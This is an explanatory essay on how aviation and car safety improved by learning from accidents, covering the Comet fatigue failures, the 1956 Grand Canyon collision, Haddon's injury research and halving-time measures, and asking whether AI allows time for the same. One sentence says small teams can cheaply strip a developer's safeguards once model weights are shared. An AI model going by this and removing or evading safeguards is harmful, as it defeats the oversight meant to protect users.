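# How past technologies learned safety from accidents, and whether AI leaves time to do the same

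## How safety is learned from accidents, and how the time it takes is measured

Accident-driven learning means making a technology safer by investigating its failures and changing designs, working practices or rules in response. Aviation, automobiles, nuclear power and chemical plants all became much safer over several decades, largely in this way. Engineers and officials discovered many of the dangers only when something crashed, melted or leaked. Artificial intelligence (AI) also has dangers, some of them disputed. Whether people can make it safer by the same method depends partly on what its failures turn out to be like. It also depends on how long a correction takes and how much the technology has changed by the time the correction is in place.

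Planning alone has rarely been enough to make a technology safe. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulates hazardous technologies, reports that social scientists broadly agree that so much is uncertain at the start of any complex undertaking that errors are inevitable. People improve their choices by noticing the errors and trying something else. The Wright brothers, for example, threw out the published tables of aerodynamic data and built their own wind tunnel to make new ones, according to The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind*.

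### The learning loop

In the learning loop, an accident leads to an investigation, then a recommendation, then a rule or redesign, and finally the installation of the change in everything in use.

Suppose a country has a thousand chairlifts. One very cold morning a chair slides back down the cable into the chair behind it, and two skiers die. Investigators recover the grip, the spring-loaded clamp that holds the chair to the cable, and test identical grips in a freezer. They find that the spring loses a third of its force below minus 25 degrees. Eighteen months after the accident they publish this finding and recommend a different steel. The lift regulator drafts a rule, revises it after objections from manufacturers and ski resorts, and issues it five years after the recommendation. New lifts have the better grip from then on. Existing lifts get it at their next major overhaul, which happens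 every ten years, so some skiers ride on grips with a known fault until the last one is replaced, sixteen and a half years after the accident.

Finding out what was wrong took only a small part of that time. Delays occur at three points in the loop, and real cases show how much time each can add.

Recognising the cause of an accident is often the quickest part of learning from it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gathers facts at the site, works out a probable cause, adopts a report and then presses for its recommendations to be carried out. According to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, it tries to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months. Recognition can take far longer when harm builds up slowly, because such harm is harder to notice than a crash. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about twenty-five years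 to accumulate, by Morone and Woodhouse's account, and the evidence on lead and asbestos took longer.

Investigators usually lack the power to make rules, so agreeing a rule is a separate step. According to Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*, the NTSB cannot order the aviation regulator, an airline or a manufacturer to adopt a recommendation. This step can take years. US workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average to develop, with a range of 15 months to 19 years, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Experts and officials blamed added procedural requirements, strict review by the courts, and changing priorities that moved attention from one standard to another.

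How long a fix takes to reach everything already in use depends mostly on how long the equipment lasts. Studies by the US Highway Loss Data Institute have found that a new car safety feature typically takes decades to reach most vehicles on the road. The average American passenger vehicle is 12.5 years old, according to the National Safety Council, so even a rule that covers every new car leaves most of the fleet unchanged for years.

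A fix still has to be checked after it is installed, because it may fail. OSHwiki, an encyclopaedia of workplace safety, describes learning from incidents as a cycle that ends with an evaluation, followed by a return to the analysis if the measure has not worked. If the new steel in the chairlift grips cracked after five winters, for example, the regulator would have to return to the analysis.

### Near misses and precursors

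Suppose that two winters before the deaths, at another resort, a chair slipped a metre down the cable on a cold day and then held. That was a near miss, an event that could have become an accident but did not. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), which drew on safety specialists from several industries, describes a near miss as a chain of events that needed only one more link to produce an accident.

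After the two skiers die, the earlier slip is also a precursor, meaning an event that showed the fault which later caused an accident. (The academy's committee used the word more loosely, for any condition or event that leads up to an accident.) The difference between a near miss and a precursor matters when people judge how much anyone should have known. Staff at the resort could have recognised the slip as a near miss on the day, but they could be certain it was a precursor only after the accident.

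Learning from near misses can start the loop before anyone dies. They happen much more often than accidents, the equipment is usually still intact, and witnesses are more willing to talk. Other organisations still need to learn the lesson too. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of European guidelines, distinguishes learning inside one organisation from learning across organisations and from learning by society, through regulations and standards. If the first resort replaced its grips without telling anyone, only that resort learned.

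A near miss is ambiguous: the failure is alarming, but a busy manager may find it reassuring that no accident followed. The space shuttle is the standard example. According to the National Academy of Engineering, insulating foam from the external tank hit the orbiter on 65 of the 79 missions for which photographs were available. Because the orbiter came home each time, NASA's engineers and managers came to regard the strikes as an acceptable risk. In 2003 a piece of foam pierced the heat protection on the left wing of the shuttle Columbia, and the orbiter broke up on re-entry. Two risk analysts had studied this sequence ten years earlier and judged it likely enough to merit attention.

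A company that knew of a near miss and did nothing may face greater legal liability after an accident, so some organisations prefer to report near misses by word of mouth and keep no written record.

### Conditions for learning from failure

Learning safety from failures requires that people can see the failures, that society can survive them, that investigators can trace them to a cause, and that the lessons still apply to the next version of the technology.

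The poisoning of bees by orchard sprays met all four conditions. Soon after American growers began using inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Orchardists took an interest because they needed the bees for pollination. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual, and found that a large share of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the blossom was over, and orchardists quickly complied. Morone and Woodhouse treat the case as an example of trial and error working well. The harm was plain and fairly local, a simple test settled the cause, and the advice still applied the following spring.

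When a technology's harm is hard to see, people may not start learning from it for years. The dangers of flight were obvious to anyone who watched a glider fall, but The Roots of Progress points out that early X-ray technicians calibrated their machines with their bare hands, not knowing that they were harming themselves. Many later had to have their hands amputated.

Survival here means that society is still able to respond. A plane crash may kill everyone on board, but investigators, regulators and manufacturers remain to learn from it. Morone and Woodhouse worried about errors that could put billions of people at risk or do irreversible damage, such as the loss of a species on which a food chain depends. An uncorrectable failure is so large or lasting that those affected cannot recover and apply its lesson. Even with good investigators, it makes no sense to rely on learning from such a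 failure.

Tracing a failure to its cause is easier for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, observes that societies have tended to manage risks better when the causal mechanism is well identified, even if the technology is new. AI's harms may be hard to trace. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI's role in causing harm is often indirect, diffuse and unpredictable, far more so than that of smoking or climate change. The number of hazards can also make risks harder to manage. More than sixty thousand chemicals were in commercial use in the United States in the 1980s, so regulators who dealt with hazards one at a time were bound to neglect many of them.

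The remaining condition is that a failure should be informative about the next version. This is easy to overlook because it usually holds in slow-moving industries. The chairlift investigation was useful because resorts kept using spring-loaded grips. If manufacturers had switched to a very different way of holding a chair, the freezer tests would have been of little use. The lessons from earlier pesticides carried over only partly to DDT. Growers had spent decades learning to wash arsenic off fruit and to leave more time between spraying and harvest, but DDT persisted in the environment and was found at high concentrations in the bodies of robins and waterfowl.

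These conditions are matters of degree, as the pesticide record suggests. Morone and Woodhouse expected trial and error to have worked badly for pesticides, but found that it had worked better than they thought possible. Long lags had slowed learning but had not prevented it, and by the 1980s most Americans appeared to be safer from pesticides than a generation earlier. But this was partly a kind of luck, since Morone and Woodhouse attributed some of it to an ecosystem that had so far tolerated pesticides better than anyone could reasonably have expected.

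### Exposure-adjusted rates

Measuring whether a technology is getting safer requires dividing harm by use. The result is called an exposure-adjusted rate, and examples include deaths per passenger boarding, deaths per vehicle-mile, and accidents per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Suppose the chairlifts killed 20 people in the year of the accident, when skiers took 100 million rides, and 30 people twelve years later, when they took 600 million. Deaths rose by half, but deaths per 100 million rides fell by three quarters, from 20 to 5.

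Counts and rates can also both fall, but by different amounts. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 7,770 people died on American roads in the first quarter of 2026, 4.3 percent fewer than a year before (*Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats*, 2026). Americans drove about 11.1 billion more miles than in the same quarter of 2025, so deaths per mile fell by more than 4.3 percent.

The choice of denominator for an accident rate can change which trips appear safer. Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, compared nine measures of airline safety then in use and judged most of them inadequate. Of the 15 US domestic jet flights that ended in fatal accidents from 1987 to 2006, only one was at cruising altitude when the trouble began, so almost all the danger is in taking off and landing. A journey from Montreal to Vancouver with two stops is therefore about three times as risky as the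 nonstop flight. A rate per mile would not reflect this difference, because the distances are nearly the same.

The figure on top of the fraction needs the same care. A year with one crash that kills hundreds, followed by a year with two accidents that kill one passenger each, looks like a doubling of danger to anyone who counts fatal accidents. Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), prefers the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it:

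$$Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of flights and $x_i$ is the share of passengers killed on flight $i$, which is zero for nearly all of them. The refinement matters because, over those same twenty years, the total accident rate per departure had a slightly negative correlation with $Q$ (−0.18). Years with higher accident rates had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of death for passengers.

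### The halving time

An exposure-adjusted rate describes one period. To compare how fast different industries improved, it helps to turn two such rates into a halving time, the number of years the rate takes to fall by half:

$$T = \frac{\text{years elapsed}}{\log_2(\text{old rate}/\text{new rate})}$$

The logarithm counts how many times the rate has halved. For the chairlifts, the old rate was 20 and the new rate 5, so the ratio is 4 and $\log_2 4 = 2$. Two halvings in twelve years give a halving time of six years. If the rate falls by the same fraction $r$ each year, the halving time is $T = \ln 2 / (-\ln(1-r))$. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives Barnett's more recent estimate for commercial flying worldwide, a fall of about 7 percent a year, or a halving time of a little under ten years.

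The formula uses only two points, not the path between them. When accidents are rare, a single accident can change the result considerably. In the two safest of the three groups of countries in Barnett's study, one crash accounted for 123 of the 153 passenger deaths from 2018 to 2022. Averages over several years are therefore better inputs than single years. A rate that has not changed has no halving time, and one that has risen gives a negative number.

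Accident rates can also fall because of better materials, better training or a change in who uses the technology, so a short halving time doesn't prove that accident investigations caused the fall.

### Adaptation time and the governance regime

Adaptation time is the time society needs to put working protections in place after a new hazard appears. It can be longer than the learning loop, which starts only when an accident happens. If the weak grips had been in service for four years before the two skiers died, the loop took sixteen and a half years and adaptation took twenty and a half.

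Learning safety can also take less time. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish reactive adaptation, which responds to harm as it happens, from proactive adaptation, which anticipates it. Anticipatory regulation sets rules by analysing possible accidents before they happen. For example, a regulator could have required freezer tests before any grip went into service.

Adaptation time depends heavily on whether a regulator already exists. A governance regime is the set of laws, regulator, investigators, industry bodies and international agreements that together manage a technology's risks. *Where risk society meets the regulatory state* (Hood, Rothstein and colleagues, 1999) describes such a regime as a set of "detector", "director" and "effector" activities. Their later book, as summarised in Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019), uses plainer terms: gathering information, setting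 standards and changing behaviour. These activities correspond closely to the stages where the learning loop loses time. Weak information-gathering delays recognition of the cause, weak standard-setting delays the rule, and weak power over behaviour leaves old equipment in use. A country with chairlifts but no lift regulator would have to create a regulator before it could issue its first rule, and the years this took would also count towards its adaptation time.

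Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which society assesses a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the effect. They think this cycle is especially hard to follow for AI because the technology changes quickly, the harm could be large, and it can arise indirectly. New problems may appear faster than institutions can deal with the old ones, and some damage may become permanent in the meantime.

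In the chairlift country, the rule was still useful when the last old grip came off because the lifts had barely changed. If manufacturers had introduced a new kind of lift every year, sixteen kinds would have come and gone by then. Software has one advantage over chairlifts, because a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change it for every user at once. That advantage disappears once other people have copies of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because even small teams can then cheaply remove the developer's safeguards.

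## Aviation from 1908 to 1958

The Wright brothers learned to fly by trial and error, but took care to keep the errors small. Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer, had lost control of a glider and broken his neck, and the brothers concluded that they had to be able to control a machine before they put an engine in it. Wilbur reasoned that a controllable machine would come down slowly and land safely if its engine failed. The Roots of Progress recounts that the brothers spent years on gliders, sometimes flying them from the ground like kites. When they rode the gliders themselves, they stayed low over the soft sand of Kitty Hawk.

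Demonstrating aeroplanes to customers was more dangerous. In 1908 Orville Wright crashed while showing one to the US Army. He was badly hurt, and his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, became the first person to die in the crash of a powered aeroplane.

### Fly-fix-fly and the first federal law

Engineers later called the industry's way of learning "fly-fix-fly". Designers built an aircraft using the best knowledge they had, pilots flew it until a problem appeared or it crashed, and the designers fixed the problem before pilots flew again. According to *The History of System Safety*, a textbook chapter, this worked best with low, slow aircraft. Early crashes killed few people at a time, and the wreck usually lay in a field where a mechanic could examine it. Engineers working on nuclear weapons and spacecraft, which had to be safe the first time, later developed "system safety" as an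 alternative to fly-fix-fly.

The United States had no federal aviation regulator until eighteen years after Selfridge's death, when the *Air Commerce Act of 1926* gave the job to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary had to register aircraft, rate their airworthiness, examine pilots periodically and write traffic rules, including rules on safe altitudes. The department could demand full details of a newly submitted aircraft's design, the calculations behind it and the materials, and could suspend or revoke certificates. The act also required the secretary to investigate accidents and publish their causes, so that companies could learn from each other's crashes.

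The industry had asked for this law. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), today's US regulator, industry leaders believed that the aeroplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action. They also stood to gain from new services, because Congress authorised the department to build and run navigation aids along designated airways and told the Weather Bureau to provide forecasts for pilots. In April 1927, William MacCracken, the official in charge of the new system, received the first federal pilot's licence. He had offered it to Orville Wright, who no longer flew and, according to the FAA's *first pilots license*, did not think he needed a federal licence to show that he had flown first.

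Congress had given the investigators a duty but few powers until it passed *An Act To amend the Air Commerce Act of 1926* (1934), which let them hold public hearings, summon witnesses and demand documents. The act required the secretary to publish a statement of the probable cause after any accident that caused death or serious injury. It also barred the use of these statements and reports in lawsuits arising from the accident. An airline could therefore help investigators without their report being used against it in court.

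The Commerce Department still both investigated crashes and ran the airways, so it could end up judging its own work. In May 1935 a TWA airliner, short of fuel and in fog, crashed in Missouri and killed Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The department's investigators put most of the blame on the airline, but a Senate committee blamed the department, partly for the state of its navigation aids.

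In 1938 Congress passed the Civil Aeronautics Act, which moved aviation out of the Commerce Department and into an independent Civil Aeronautics Authority. A separate three-member Air Safety Board investigated accidents. In 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt divided the work again. The Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), back under the Commerce Department, ran the airways and air traffic control. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) wrote safety rules and investigated accidents.

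### Annex 13 and the question of blame

By the 1940s an aircraft built in one country might belong to an airline in a second and crash in a third. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, requires the country where a foreign aircraft crashes to hold an inquiry if anyone has died or been seriously injured. The country where the aircraft is registered may send observers and must receive the findings. *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2001) sets out the procedures. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted the first edition in April 1951.

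Annex 13 is best known for the principle that investigations exist to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. SKYbrary's *Introduction to Accident Investigation* (2023) gives the current wording, in which prevention is the "sole objective". The practical argument for this principle is that investigators need to know what happened, and a pilot or engineer who expects punishment has a reason to keep quiet. Confidential reporting schemes later applied the same idea to near misses.

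The principle may be younger than the annex. The objective of an investigation first appears in ICAO's list of amendments as a subject of a revision adopted in December 1975. A 1994 revision strengthened the objective and added a provision separating investigations from any proceedings to apportion blame. In the early 1950s a public inquiry could still be asked to decide both what caused a crash and whose fault it was, as happened in the most famous investigation of the period.

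### The Comet

In May 1952, the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, for its engines to be economical. People cannot breathe properly at that height, so the crew kept the cabin pressure 8.25 pounds per square inch above the pressure outside, a difference about 50 percent greater than usual. The cabin therefore swelled slightly on every climb and relaxed on every descent.

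Repeated loading of this kind can break metal that would easily bear the same load once. Engineers knew about this effect, called fatigue, but until the middle of 1952 they worried about it mainly in wings. De Havilland believed that a cabin that survived twice its working pressure would not fail from fatigue in service, and the British airworthiness authority, the Air Registration Board, agreed. This test was stricter than the rules, which required only one and a third times the working pressure.

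Opinion then began to change, and in June 1953 the board proposed that manufacturers test pressure cabins with 15,000 repeated loadings. This was anticipatory regulation, but Comets had already been carrying passengers for a year. De Havilland took a front section of cabin from its earlier tests and loaded it repeatedly. In September 1953 the metal cracked at the corner of a window, after about 18,000 cycles in all. The company expected each Comet to make 10,000 flights, so it took the result as proof of an ample margin.

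On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, and all 35 people on board died. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet services the next day. A committee of engineers listed everything that might have gone wrong, and mechanics modified the aircraft to deal with each possibility. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause. It also considered fatigue in the wings, but nobody at de Havilland suspected the cabin, because of those 18,000 cycles. The minister's safety advisers admitted that no one had found a satisfactory explanation, but they recommended a return to service because "everything humanly possible" had been done. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples at about the same point in its climb, killing 21 people, and the government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

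BOAC and the government had skipped a step in the learning loop by going from the accident to the redesign without finding the cause. Most of the evidence was still on the seabed. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes how the Royal Navy searched for the Elba wreckage at depths of 70 to 100 fathoms (roughly 130 to 180 metres), using underwater television for the first time in such a search. By the end of August the searchers had raised about 70 percent of the aircraft, far more than anyone had expected in March. The Naples wreck lay too deep for searchers to recover much of it.

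In April, before the rest of the wreckage had been recovered, Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, decided to test a whole cabin for fatigue. Two aircraft had failed in similar circumstances, and the modifications made after Elba seemed to rule out many other causes. Investigators took a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, put its fuselage in a tank, and filled both with water. Pumping more water into the cabin raised the pressure as a climb would, while machinery bent the wings to imitate gusts. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a failing cabin would only split. Compressed air would have burst the cabin with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. The water around the fuselage also kept the weight of the water inside from distorting the test.

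The cabin split after another 1,830 simulated flights, making 3,060 in all. The failure started at the corner of a window. Algae from the water had stained part of the broken edge, which showed that a crack had existed for several cycles before it suddenly spread.

| Cabin | Pressurised flights or test cycles |
|---|---|
| Life de Havilland expected | 10,000 |
| De Havilland's test section, cracked in 1953 | about 18,000 |
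| Comet in the Farnborough tank, at failure | 3,060 |
| Comet lost near Elba | 1,290 |
| Comet lost near Naples | 900 |

The window corners explain why de Havilland's test section had lasted six times as long as the cabin in the tank. The metal around an opening carries the load that the missing metal would have carried, and this load is most concentrated at sharp corners. De Havilland had calculated an average stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch over two or three inches of skin. Farnborough put gauges close to the window's edge and estimated 43,000 at the worst point, about two thirds of the stress that would break the alloy in a single loading.

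De Havilland objected that this could not be right. At twice the working pressure, the same point would have carried 86,000, well beyond the breaking strength of the metal, yet the test section had survived that pressure. The court's technical advisers explained that the alloy stretches before it breaks, and the most heavily loaded metal passes some of its load to the metal around it. The stretch is permanent, so the corners carry less stress the next time the cabin is pressurised. By testing the section for strength first, de Havilland had accidentally made it more resistant to fatigue than any Comet in service. The court called this at least a partial explanation. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* treats it as the main one.

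Fatigue was a very good inference from the tank test, but there was still room for doubt about the two crashes. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, thought it improbable that two cabins would fail at around 1,000 flights if 3,000 was a typical life. Farnborough replied that the lives of supposedly identical structures under high stress can differ by a factor of nine or more, and that those of these three cabins differed by little more than three. The wreckage made the case much stronger. Farnborough dropped wooden models of a Comet from a balloon to see how the pieces would scatter, and eventually extended the search back along the flight path. An Italian fishing boat then brought up a piece of the cabin roof containing two small windows for radio aerials. The metal at one corner showed fatigue beside a bolt hole, and the first fracture had started in that area.

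The law officers also asked the court whether anyone had been negligent. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report found that no one had been, because de Havilland had followed what was then good engineering practice.

De Havilland promised thicker skin and redesigned windows, and later Comets had oval windows. The Air Registration Board said it would require at least two airframes of each new type for testing, one for strength and one for fatigue. In July 1956, two and a half years after the Elba crash, British rules began to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests. That was quick compared with most safety rules. According to the FAA, the Comet was a "safe-life" aircraft, whose critical parts were meant to last a calculated number of flights, while Boeing and others built "fail-safe" jets, in which other parts could take the load if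 one cracked. Modern "damage tolerance" rules combine the two ideas, requiring an aircraft to remain safe with a crack in it until the next inspection.

The Comet crashes seem to have had a precursor, although the FAA also holds that they had none because the technology was so new. Four months before Elba, the test section cracked at a window corner, the same kind of place where the cabin failed in the tank. The engineers saw the crack but misjudged how soon it would matter. Their mistake led to 56 deaths and lost de Havilland its lead. Finding and fixing the fault took four years, according to the Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*, and by then Boeing and Douglas dominated the jet market.

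### The Grand Canyon collision

Unlike the Comet's fault, which was hard to see, the one that led to the next major change in American aviation was well known, and officials had been describing it for years.

On 30 June 1956 a TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 left Los Angeles three minutes apart, on routes that crossed near the Grand Canyon. United planned to fly at 21,000 feet and TWA at 19,000. According to the FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, the TWA crew asked to climb to 21,000 feet, and a controller refused because of the United flight. The crew then asked to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds, and the controller agreed, which put them at 21,000 feet anyway. They were now under visual flight rules, which left pilots to watch for other aircraft themselves.

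Both crews later reported that they were at 21,000 feet and expected to cross the same line at 10:31. A controller in Salt Lake City had both reports by about 10:13. The aircraft were outside controlled airspace, so the rules did not require a warning, and the controller did not give one. The aircraft collided at about 10:31, killing all 128 people on board.

The CAB found that the pilots had not seen each other in time. It could not tell why, but it listed clouds, the limits of cockpit windows and human eyesight, and a shortage of air traffic control staff and equipment among the possible reasons. It made no recommendations. Telling pilots to look harder would not have solved much, because another aircraft on a constant collision course may appear motionless in the windscreen, which makes it very hard to notice.

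Experts already knew that air traffic management was inadequate. A committee had recommended a modern system of radio navigation in 1948, and Congress had accepted its plan. But the CAA's budget fell in the early 1950s, while civil and military officials argued over whose navigation equipment to adopt. Away from the big airports, controllers had no radar and tracked flights on slips of paper. In 1955 a government study, the Harding Report, found that the need for better traffic management had become critical. In February 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis to plan a new system. That month Jerome Lederer, the director of the Flight Safety Foundation, warned that a collision between two large airliners was the worst thing that could happen to aviation.

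There had also been many smaller collisions. The FAA counts 65 in the United States between 1950 and 1955 in its historical chronology (2022), but 80 on its page about the Grand Canyon accident. None involved two large airliners. These collisions had shown that pilots could not always see and avoid one another, but they had not produced the public pressure that followed the Grand Canyon accident.

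Civil and military officials then agreed on a combined navigation system within two months. The CAA's funds for airway facilities rose from $16 million in fiscal 1956 to $75 million in fiscal 1957. Curtis warned in May 1957 of "a crisis in the making" and proposed an independent aviation agency. That August, Congress created a temporary board to modernise the airways until such an agency could be set up. The CAB also required flight recorders on large airliners certified to fly above 25,000 feet. This was its third attempt, after it had withdrawn a 1941 rule because of wartime shortages and a 1947 rule because no reliable recorder was available.

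In December 1957 the CAA designated the airspace above 24,000 feet as a control area, but in good weather pilots could still choose to fly there under visual rules, unseen by controllers. The same freedom had allowed the earlier collision. Two more collisions, both between military and civil aircraft, followed in the spring of 1958. In June, according to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, Eisenhower asked Congress to act swiftly, and he signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August.

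*Air Law*, a contemporary note in the Michigan Law Review, argues that it took several major tragedies to make Congress act. The dates mostly support this. Some reform was probably coming anyway, since Curtis was at work before the Grand Canyon collision, but the law came ten years after the 1948 plan and within twenty-six months of the collision.

Under the new law, a Federal Aviation Agency, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration, took over the airways and air safety from the Commerce Department. Its head reported directly to the president. Congress left accident investigation with the CAB, which meant that the agency running air traffic control would not decide whether air traffic control was at fault in a crash. The NTSB took over investigations in 1967.

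## Automobiles from 1899 to today

On 13 September 1899 an electric taxi in New York City hit Henry Bliss as he stepped off a streetcar. He died the next morning, and historians usually count him as the first person to die in a car accident in the United States. Congress did not give anyone general authority over the safety of car design until 1966. By then more than one and a half million Americans had died on the roads.

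### Why regulation of the car took so long

The 1956 Grand Canyon air collision killed 128 people at once, and Congress reorganised aviation within twenty-six months. About as many people died on American roads every thirty hours that year, but they died one or two at a time in scattered places, and local police dealt with each crash separately.

The historian Peter Norton's *Four Paradigms* (2015) warns against assuming that Americans of the 1920s tolerated traffic deaths just because they did not respond as later generations would. *Traffic Fatalities* (Dawid, 2012) recounts the outrage in Cincinnati in 1923 over children killed by cars. Residents collected about 42,000 signatures for an ordinance requiring every car in the city to have a governor, a device that would limit the car to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motor clubs campaigned against the ordinance, and voters rejected it.

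After that, officials mostly tried to change people and roads. *Fighting Traffic* (Norton, 2008) describes how Americans rebuilt their cities for the car and came to see streets as places for driving. According to a University of North Carolina summary of Norton's work, the "Three Es" of engineering, education and enforcement dominated traffic safety from the 1920s to the 1960s. Officials blamed reckless drivers, "jaywalkers" and badly designed roads.

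This theory affected what investigators looked for. In the late 1960s, the physician William Haddon complained in his paper *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem* that investigators rarely examined the vehicles properly, so the usual statistics rarely listed the vehicle as a cause. If a driver skidded into a tree, the police could record that he had been speeding and miss that the steering column had crushed his chest. Most of the millions of investigations could not have led to a safer car.

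### Surviving the crash

The alternative theory came from Hugh De Haven, an American pilot training with the Royal Flying Corps in Canada. In 1917 he was the only survivor of a mid-air collision. Most people put such escapes down to luck, according to *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)* (Ramsey, 2015). De Haven spent the rest of his service collecting the bodies of other airmen, and came to believe that engineers could have prevented many of the injuries he saw.

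He returned to the problem in 1935, after seeing a car accident that badly injured the driver's face. He dropped eggs onto foam from a height of ten feet. Then he collected newspaper reports of people who had fallen from great heights and worked out the forces on their bodies. His 1942 paper described eight falls, of 50 to 150 feet. For someone who falls a height $h$ and comes to rest over a distance $d$, the average deceleration in multiples of gravity is roughly

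$$\frac{a}{g} \approx \frac{h}{d}$$

If a person falls 50 feet onto earth that gives way by six inches, their average deceleration is about 100 times gravity. If the surface gives way by only one inch, the average is 600 times gravity. The survivors De Haven studied had landed on surfaces that gave way, and the force had spread over much of the body. He concluded that people could briefly withstand about 200 times gravity.

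A car that hits a wall at 30 miles an hour is moving as fast as if it had fallen about 30 feet. If its front crumples by two feet and a belt slows the driver with it, the driver's average deceleration is only about 15 times gravity. An unbelted driver keeps moving at 30 miles an hour until the steering wheel or windscreen stops him over a few inches, so his deceleration is several times higher.

De Haven founded a project at Cornell University in 1942 to study injuries in aircraft crashes, and another in 1953 for cars, according to *Safety in accidents*, a history of his work. New York's chief medical examiner had objected in 1941 that no two people were alike, so nobody could generalise about injuries. But the Cornell researchers used a standard form for every crash and found patterns.

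John Stapp, an Air Force doctor, tested on himself how much deceleration the human body could withstand. In December 1954 he rode a rocket sled in New Mexico to 632 miles an hour and stopped in little more than a second, with a peak deceleration of about 46 times gravity. The stop temporarily blinded him. Stapp had noticed that the Air Force was losing more men in car crashes than in plane crashes, and he began running crash tests on cars as well.

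### The Haddon matrix

Haddon turned this research into a general method. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), he compared injuries with infectious diseases. A car carries the mechanical energy that causes a crash injury, much as a mosquito carries the parasite that causes malaria. Officials can therefore protect people by keeping the energy from reaching them too fast, even if they cannot stop every crash.

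Haddon also argued that crashes were common enough to design for. He estimated that at least one car in five would at some time be in a crash that injured someone inside it, and that about one in thirty would injure or kill a pedestrian. For comparison, before there were vaccines, fewer than one in a thousand people who swallowed the polio virus developed the disease.

The Haddon matrix divides a crash into three phases (before, during and after) and three sets of factors (person, vehicle and environment). Suppose that on a wet night in 1960 a drunk driver takes a bend too fast on worn tyres, leaves the road and hits a pole at 30 miles an hour. He is not wearing a seat belt. Fuel leaks from the car, and the ambulance takes forty minutes.

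| | Driver | Car | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Drunk and speeding | Worn tyres | Sharp, unlit bend |
| During | No belt | Rigid steering column | Solid pole beside the road |
| After | Age and poor health | Leaking fuel tank | Slow ambulance, untrained crew |

Each of the nine cells suggests a way to save him. A police officer would probably have filled in only the top left cell. Education and enforcement dealt mainly with that cell, and road engineering with the top right one. A seat belt, a collapsible steering column or a pole that broke away might have saved the driver even though he was drunk. The bottom row mattered too. Haddon cited a survey of 133 towns and cities, which found that fewer than 60 percent specified what first-aid equipment an ambulance must carry. Newer versions, such as Iowa DOT's *Sample Haddon Matrix Applied to Motor Vehicle Crashes*, add a fourth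 column for the social environment.

### Nader and the 1966 Acts

The lawyer Ralph Nader brought the crash researchers' findings to the public in November 1965 with his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which argued that manufacturers knew how to make crashes more survivable but preferred to spend money on styling. Its first chapter blamed the Chevrolet Corvair's rear suspension for making drivers lose control. A 1972 government study found that the Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars of its time, but the case for better crash protection did not depend on that chapter.

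A Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff was already holding hearings on road safety. In March 1966 the president of General Motors, James Roche, apologised to it because the company had hired private detectives to investigate Nader. Crash protection had been a subject for specialists until then, and the scandal, rather than any single large accident, made it front-page news. The Senate passed a vehicle safety bill in June by 76 votes to none, and President Lyndon Johnson signed two Acts on 9 September.

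The Highway Safety Act covered state programmes, such as driver licensing and emergency services, while the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act covered the car itself. Haddon became the first head of the agencies that carried out the Acts. Congress reorganised these agencies as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 1970.

NHTSA regulates cars mainly through Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set minimum levels of performance. By law, each standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and have objective criteria. Standard 203, for example, limits the force on a dummy's chest when the dummy hits the steering wheel at 15 miles an hour. The manufacturer decides how to meet the limit and certifies its own cars, whereas the FAA must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft carries passengers. NHTSA tests some cars after they go on sale and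 can order recalls.

Most of the first standards took effect in January 1968, twenty-six years after De Haven's paper. Some of the technology was less effective than its advocates had hoped. Haddon cited preliminary research suggesting that energy-absorbing steering columns were cutting drivers' injuries and deaths by 70 to 80 percent, but NHTSA later found that they reduced drivers' deaths in frontal crashes by about 12 percent.

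### The airbag

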